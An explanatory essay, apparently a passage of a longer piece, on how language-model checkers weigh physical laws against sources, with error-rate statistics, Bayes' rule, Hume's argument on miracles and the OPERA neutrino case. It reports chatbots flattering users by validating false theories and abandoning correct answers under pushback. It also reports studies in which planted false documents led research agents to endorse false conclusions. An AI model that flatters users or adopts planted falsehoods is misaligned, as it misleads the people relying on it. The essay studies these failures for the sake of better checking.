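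A more consistent calculation uses DeepSeek V4 Flash with voting for both rates and counts either label as a flag. In that setup, the model caught 94.7% of fatal violations and flagged 31.9% of valid protocols. A flag would then be right 75% of the time if half of all claims were bad, and 3% of the time if one in a hundred were. If the paper's accuracy figures are correct and its false-alarm table is not, the false-alarm rate was at least 46%, and a flag would be right at most 67% and 2% of the time in those two cases. In every version, most flags are wrong when violations are rare.

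### What newer models can do

Successors to the models in PhysDox do much better on related tests. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found over half of 29 equation and proof errors from the SPOT benchmark. Earlier, o3 had found 21.1% of SPOT's errors of all kinds. In Yang and Wang's finer tests of beams and disks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol again rejected every impossible design, including some only 0.01% beyond the limit, and flagged no valid ones.

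Nusrat's October 2026 test included several current models. In the version summarised below, each model saw the data and a colleague's final result, but not the working. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to a clinic where 1% of results are wrong.

| Model | Errors caught | False alarms | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 2% | 34% |
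| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 4% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% | 11% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 12% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92% | 36% | 3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90% | 85% | 1% |

Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 caught the same share of errors, but a flag from Opus would be more than twice as likely to be right. When violations are rare, a small difference in false alarms matters more than a small difference in errors caught. Small differences in false alarms are also hard to measure. GPT-6.1 Sol raised no false alarms on 150 correct results, but a checker with a true rate of 1% or 2% could do the same. Nusrat's cautious lower bounds on precision for the five strongest checkers range from 10% to 28%.

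These results probably overstate how well the same models would do on PhysDox. Nusrat's problems supplied every input and contained at most one error, usually a large one, while a fatal flaw in PhysDox may be a single phrase in a long protocol. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was tested on both, caught 92% of the errors in Nusrat's problems but at most 62.6% of the fatal violations in PhysDox.

Checkers usually raised fewer false alarms when they were shown the working. The small open model gpt-oss-20b flagged 38.7% of correct results as wrong when it was given only the result, but 5.3% when it was given each step. Acting on a false alarm could also introduce an error, because all 16 that Sonnet 5.5 raised when given only the result came with a wrong correction.

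A checker can also make the mistake it is supposed to find. Nusrat tested this with a correction for distance in radiotherapy. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance from its source, and in these problems the machine's output was measured slightly further away than the point under treatment. Leaving out the correction makes the machine's setting 3.0% to 6.5% too high. Sonnet 5.5 left it out of all 20 of its own calculations. When it then checked a colleague's results, it accepted all 20 that contained the same mistake and flagged 19 of the 20 correct ones as wrong.

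Models that knew the correction did not always notice when a worksheet left it out. Opus 5.5 applied it in all 20 of its own calculations but accepted 6 of the 20 worksheets that omitted it. GPT-6 Luna applied it in 17 of its own calculations but accepted 16 of the 20 worksheets. US guidance for medical physicists recommends that the second check of such a calculation use a separate method and separate data, so that one misunderstanding is less likely to affect both the calculation and the check.

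## Deciding between a law and a source that contradicts it

A calculation may still rule out something that a careful source reports, even after an independent second check. The checker has a law and a few lines of arithmetic, while the source may have a measurement and years of experience with the subject. There are good arguments for trusting either one, and they differ mainly over who is more likely to have made a mistake.

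### Hume's argument for the law

The classic argument for siding with the law comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he considered how to judge a witness's report of a miracle, which he defined as a violation of a law of nature. He argued that a sensible person believes things in proportion to the evidence. The evidence for a law is that experience has never gone against it. Trust in witnesses also comes from experience, but witnesses sometimes lie or make mistakes. The listener should therefore ask which would be stranger, a failure of the law or a false report, and "always reject the greater miracle".

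Testimony can outweigh the evidence for a law. Hume imagined historians in every language agreeing that the whole Earth went dark for eight days in January 1600, and thought people should accept this and look for the cause. Parsons points out in *Hume on Miracles* that Hume allows testimony to establish events contrary to the usual course of nature, but not to prove a miracle on which to found a religion. Hume also requires the witnesses to be numerous, educated, sensible and honest.

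One premise is that past experience covers the case. Hume knew that this premise could fail, and discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost because he had lived only in a hot climate. In Hume's view, the prince reasoned well but was wrong. Hume explained that frost was outside the prince's experience but didn't contradict it, since the prince had never seen water in a Russian winter. A checker who applies a law beyond its tested scope can go wrong in the same way, as did the chemists who rejected Belousov's reaction.

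Another premise is that a report of a very improbable event should be believed only if the witness is even less likely to be wrong. Richard Price, the minister who published Thomas Bayes's work on probability, objected in 1767 that people rightly believe improbable reports all the time. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with a million tickets, and 1% of its lottery reports contain a random misprint. That number had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, but the report is 99% likely to be right, because a misprint could just as easily have produced any other number.

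The decision therefore depends on how likely the source is to make this particular mistake. A misprint is very unlikely to produce ticket 79,412, but a meter that responds badly to electrical spikes can easily make a motor seem to create energy. Hume's argument still holds, despite Price's objection, for claims like Joseph Newman's, where a common error would produce exactly the result claimed.

### The case for deferring to experts

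John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that thinking for oneself can be the less rational choice. One of his examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone.

His argument is especially strong against a checker who knows only the textbook law. Researchers who publish on heat pumps know about conservation of energy, so if their result seems to violate it, they probably know about an input that the checker has left out. Sources also supply facts that no law can, which is why models did so much better on Matter-of-Fact when they could read the source paper. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that claims in chatbots' answers were more factual when they were supported by retrieved web pages than when no page supported them.

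Deferring to a source means assuming that the source has considered the problem and that any remaining mistake would be too subtle for an outsider to see. Neither assumption held for the multiplication error in the study of black plastic utensils. Expertise helps most when the disagreement is about a law's scope, such as whether a chemical mixture is near equilibrium, and least when it is about a step that anyone can repeat.

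Philosophers also disagree about how far deference should go. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's judgment should replace a layperson's own reasons rather than be weighed with them. Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who deferred this way would have no grounds for rejecting even an authority's most outrageous statements. A checker meant to catch such statements has to weigh the source and the calculation together.

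### How much a flag should change the odds

Bayes' rule combines the two kinds of evidence:

P(true | flag) / P(false | flag) = [P(true) / P(false)] × [P(flag | true) / P(flag | false)]

The left-hand side is the odds that a claim is true once the checker has flagged it. The first bracket is the odds before the check, which depend on how often that kind of source is right about that kind of claim. The second bracket is the false-alarm rate divided by the share of false claims that the checker flags.

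Suppose that, given its source, a claim has 9 to 1 odds of being true. A checker with the *PhysDox* error rates used earlier flags 79.8% of false claims and 20.9% of true ones, so a flag is 3.8 times as likely on a false claim. The flag lowers the odds to about 2.4 to 1, which means the claim is still about 70% likely to be true. If a unit check flags 80% of false claims but only 0.1% of true ones, its flag is 800 times as likely on a false claim and leaves the claim only about 1% likely to be true.

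Both results hold only if every false claim breaks a law. If only a tenth of them do, and each checker flags the other false claims as often as it flags true ones, the first checker flags 0.1 × 79.8% + 0.9 × 20.9% of false claims, or 26.8%. Its ratio then falls from 3.8 to about 1.3, and the unit check's falls from 800 to about 81.

| Check | After a flag, if every false claim breaks a law | After a flag, if a tenth do | After a pass, if a tenth do |
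|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates like those in *PhysDox* | 70% likely to be true | 88% | 91% |
| Units, with one false alarm per thousand | 1% | 10% | 91% |

A pass barely changes the original 90%, because most false claims pass too.

The figures used for the source's accuracy and the checker's false-alarm rate have to fit the kind of claim in question. A newspaper that is right 90% of the time is right less often when it reports free energy. A checker that seldom flags routine claims may flag every claim about heat pumps, so its average false-alarm rate understates the rate for surprising results from specialists.

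When a checker wrongly flags a claim, the error is usually in the check, not the law. Suppose that, for a surprising but true claim, the checker has a 2% chance of misjudging the law's scope, a 3% chance of mistranslating the sentence, and a 0.1% chance of miscalculating, while the law has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. The false-alarm rate is then about 5%, and a faulty law causes only about one in 50,000 of those false alarms. These figures are invented, but reasonable ones for a well-tested law would put the causes in much the same order.

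If a second, independent checker with a ratio of 3.8 also flagged the claim, the claim's probability would fall from 70% to 38%. It would stay at 70% if the second checker had left out the same input as the first.

### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, a group of more than 150 physicists, reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. The group had timed neutrinos, which pass through rock almost unhindered, over the 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive 60 nanoseconds sooner, a lead of about 18 metres.

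This was a careful source with a strong result. The lead was six times the estimated uncertainty, and a random fluctuation that large would occur about once in 500 million tries. The physicists spent months looking for a mistake, and when they found none, they asked others to examine the work instead of announcing that relativity was wrong.

The law was also well supported. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star reached the Earth about three hours before its light, which had taken longer to escape from the star. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. Those neutrinos carried far less energy than the ones from CERN, so the comparison left open whether more energetic neutrinos could travel faster than light. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow soon calculated that neutrinos as energetic as CERN's would lose much of their energy on the way to Gran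 Sasso if they did. ICARUS, another detector there, found no sign of this loss.

In November the OPERA group repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses, and 20 more neutrinos arrived early by about the same amount. The shorter pulses ruled out an error in estimating when each neutrino had left CERN, but the signals still passed through the same timing equipment. In February 2012 the group announced that a fibre-optic cable carrying the time signal from a GPS receiver had not been properly connected. This delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds and made the neutrinos seem early, though a clock fault partly offset the effect. ICARUS, which had its own timing system, then measured a speed consistent with that of light.

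The figure of one in 500 million covered random variation and the errors the group had thought of, but not a loose cable. Suppose the chance of an unnoticed timing fault was one in a hundred, and the chance that neutrinos travel faster than light was one in a million. If both would produce the same early arrival, the fault is 10,000 times as likely to be the cause. This puts numbers on Hume's comparison, which most physicists made informally at the time. They could conclude from it that a mistake was likely, but not where it was, so they still needed the inspection and the independent measurement.

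### What models do when a text contradicts them

Search tools create the same conflict whenever a web page disagrees with what a language model learned in training. In an early test, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, changed the answers in documents on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, by amounts that ranged from slight to absurd. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. (Those figures come from the paper's results table; its text gives half as much for Opus.)

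Models adopted false values less often when those values were further from their own answers. This resembles a crude feasibility judgment, but it would miss many violations of physical limits, because a value only slightly above a limit is still impossible.

Newer models also follow false text readily. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each question, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. GPT-5.5 followed it 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.1%, though a model might reasonably have taken the sentence as part of the question. When the models had already given their own answers, the rates fell to 84.0% and 85.1%. This suggests that a checker should do its calculation before it reads the source, although the questions were mostly about creative works.

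Asking a model to verify a text can make it more likely to accept the text's false claims. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models questions about news events from before their training data ended, along with fluent passages that supported a false answer. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time when the prompt told it to settle conflicts with the answer it believed. The rate rose to 74.8% when the prompt instead told it to check that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and then to answer from the passage or not at all. For o4-mini, an older reasoning model, the rate rose from 33.9% to 87.0%.

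The second prompt told the model to check whether the passage was relevant and coherent, a check that a well-written false passage would pass. It also made GPT-5.1 refuse to answer from many true passages, which cut its accuracy on those from 92.3% to 62.5%. A third prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to give priority to its own knowledge. This restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had given up under the second prompt, with almost no loss on true passages. But the third prompt works only where the model has relevant knowledge. For events after its training data ended, o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers.

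Longer research tasks are vulnerable too. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, added false documents to the search results of systems that write research reports. A single document raised the share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion from 0% to an average of 54.7%. In tests with three documents, the share was 61.0% when the documents looked like scientific papers and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts.

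The three models used in these systems had each recognized all the documents as misleading when Zhu and colleagues asked them directly, with web search available. Narrow questions also worked better in Yang and Wang's test of overloaded beams, so a system that produces reports should check claims as a separate task.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant test. The researchers wrote 540 false claims, including 135 that can't be true because they break a rule of mathematics or logic, a physical law or a fixed institutional rule. One concerned a largest prime number, which Euclid proved doesn't exist. Six copies of a model exchanged messages and searched a small simulated web. One copy had instructions to promote a false claim and publish articles supporting it.

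Yu and colleagues found that four Qwen models accepted none of the impossible claims when asked directly. After ten rounds of messages and searches, the copies with no instruction to promote the claim accepted 82.4% of them, not far below the 97.8% for highly plausible claims. Yu and colleagues don't give separate figures for stronger models on impossible claims. Over all 540 claims, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 35.1% and GPT-5.5 accepted 50.4%, compared with 0.2% and 2.6% when asked directly.

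This was a hard test because the simulated web contained nothing that refuted the claims, but a model can use Euclid's proof without finding it on a web page. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-8B, a correction sent to every copy reduced acceptance of all the claims from 84.4% to 27.8%. A checker could send such a correction automatically when a claim fails a calculation.

A fixed instruction to trust the text, or to trust the model, won't solve the problem. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, scored answers as +1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if the model declined to answer. If a share π of the texts is right, any fixed rule has an average score of

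π × (its score on right texts) + (1 − π) × (its score on wrong texts).

Tested methods that follow the text typically score around 0.7 when the text is right and −0.6 when it is wrong. A rule with those scores would average 0.57 if 90% of texts were right, but −0.08 if only 40% were.

The size of a disagreement does not show which side is wrong. One existing method relies more on a text the more that text changes the model's prediction. When the text was wrong, the average change was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). On questions the model could answer correctly by itself, this method gave a wrong answer for 70% of the wrong texts, compared with 20% for ordinary reading. A calculation from a physical law is more useful because it tests the claim itself.

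### When the user insists

Users can also be the source of a false claim, and they can repeat it for hours. In July 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a 30-year-old man who had asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his amateur theory of faster-than-light travel. ChatGPT told him the theory was sound. He became convinced he had made a breakthrough, and later went to hospital with manic episodes.

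The next month, the *New York Times* described a Canadian recruiter who had spent about 300 hours over three weeks developing a mathematical theory with ChatGPT, including ideas for a levitation machine. He asked more than 50 times for a reality check, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. When he then described the work to Google's Gemini, it put the chance that the theory was real at close to zero.

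Such cases don't show how common the problem is, but experiments have found the same weakness on a smaller scale. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues disputed three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. Their objections turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 15% of cases, and objections that included a citation were the most harmful. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov and colleagues asked models to prove theorems altered to be false. GPT-5, the best model in the test, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced.

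Under Bayes' rule, a user's insistence alone should not change the model's estimate of whether a claim is true, because people repeat wrong theories about as persistently as right ones. But if the user explains that the sealed box giving out 100 watts contains plutonium, that new information is a good reason to withdraw the flag.

A long conversation also fills the model's input with the user's theory, so *textual prevalence* favours the theory, as it favoured the repeated table in Schuster and colleagues' test. To get an honest assessment, it helps to start a new conversation and present the theory as someone else's. Checking the units is a good first step, since some homemade theories add quantities of different kinds.

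### What developers ask of their models

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should match its confidence to evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. The constitution also describes how truth-seeking can take courage, for example to disagree with an expert or to criticise a speculative idea instead of offering empty validation. Claude should normally trust an established programming tool but be sceptical of unreliable websites.

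OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, relies more on sources. On disputed subjects, it asks models to give each view attention in proportion to its support, particularly from reliable sources. It also says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question, and that a model should not change its position just to agree with the user. Models should treat instructions inside documents and search results as information rather than orders, which protects them from commands on a web page but not from convincing false claims.

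xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has been the most openly hostile to deference. In April 2025 its founder, Elon Musk, wrote that Grok was reasoning from first principles and finding answers that did not exist on the internet. He gave rocket engines and electrochemistry as examples, which are good subjects for this approach because known equations cover much of them. Instructions that xAI published the next month told the version of Grok that replies to posts on X to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

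Stated policies don't guarantee behaviour. The Model Spec already warned against flattery when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because its responses were too agreeable. That July, xAI acknowledged that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said, so it was still deferring to a source, though not a mainstream one.

The documents from Anthropic and OpenAI set out aims, but neither includes a procedure for handling cases where a calculation contradicts a credible source. A developer who wants consistent behaviour here has to write one.

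### Four ways to respond

A checker can reject the claim, report the conflict, recheck its own work or defer to the source.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The claim fails a firm law on its most favourable reading, and independent checks agree | A motor with no fuel runs a pump for ever |
| Report the conflict | The claim is possible only under a condition that nobody has confirmed | A 300-watt machine collects 1,000 litres of water a day, which requires humidity above about 83% |
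| Recheck | The source is good, and the checker chose the system boundary or the wording of the test | A heat pump delivers more energy than it takes from the socket |
| Defer | No law settles the claim, and the source is reliable | A biography gives someone's date of birth |

When a claim from a good source fails a test, the checker should normally recheck the test first, because it is usually the part most likely to be wrong and rechecking takes little effort. The checker can redraw the system's boundary, look for a missing input, and read the original source instead of a press summary. If the violation remains, the checker can either reject the claim or report the conflict.

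That choice depends on how bad a mistake would be. Under Pham and Tran's scoring, a system should give its most likely answer whenever that answer is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses *c* times as many points as a right one gains, the threshold rises to *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 90% when *c* is 9. At that threshold, the checker should report the conflict for the claim that remained 70% likely after a flag, because it is too uncertain to accept or reject. The checker can reject the claim that fell to 1% after the unit check, because that claim is 99% likely to be false.

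Models may need a fixed format to do this well. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), which tests assistants on conflicting records of a user's preferences, found that models recognised conflicts more reliably than they asked for clarification. A program can require every conflict report to name the law, the source and the missing fact. A report on the neutrinos might have read: "Either these neutrinos travelled faster than light, or the timing is wrong by about 60 nanoseconds. A detector with its own timing system could show which is true."
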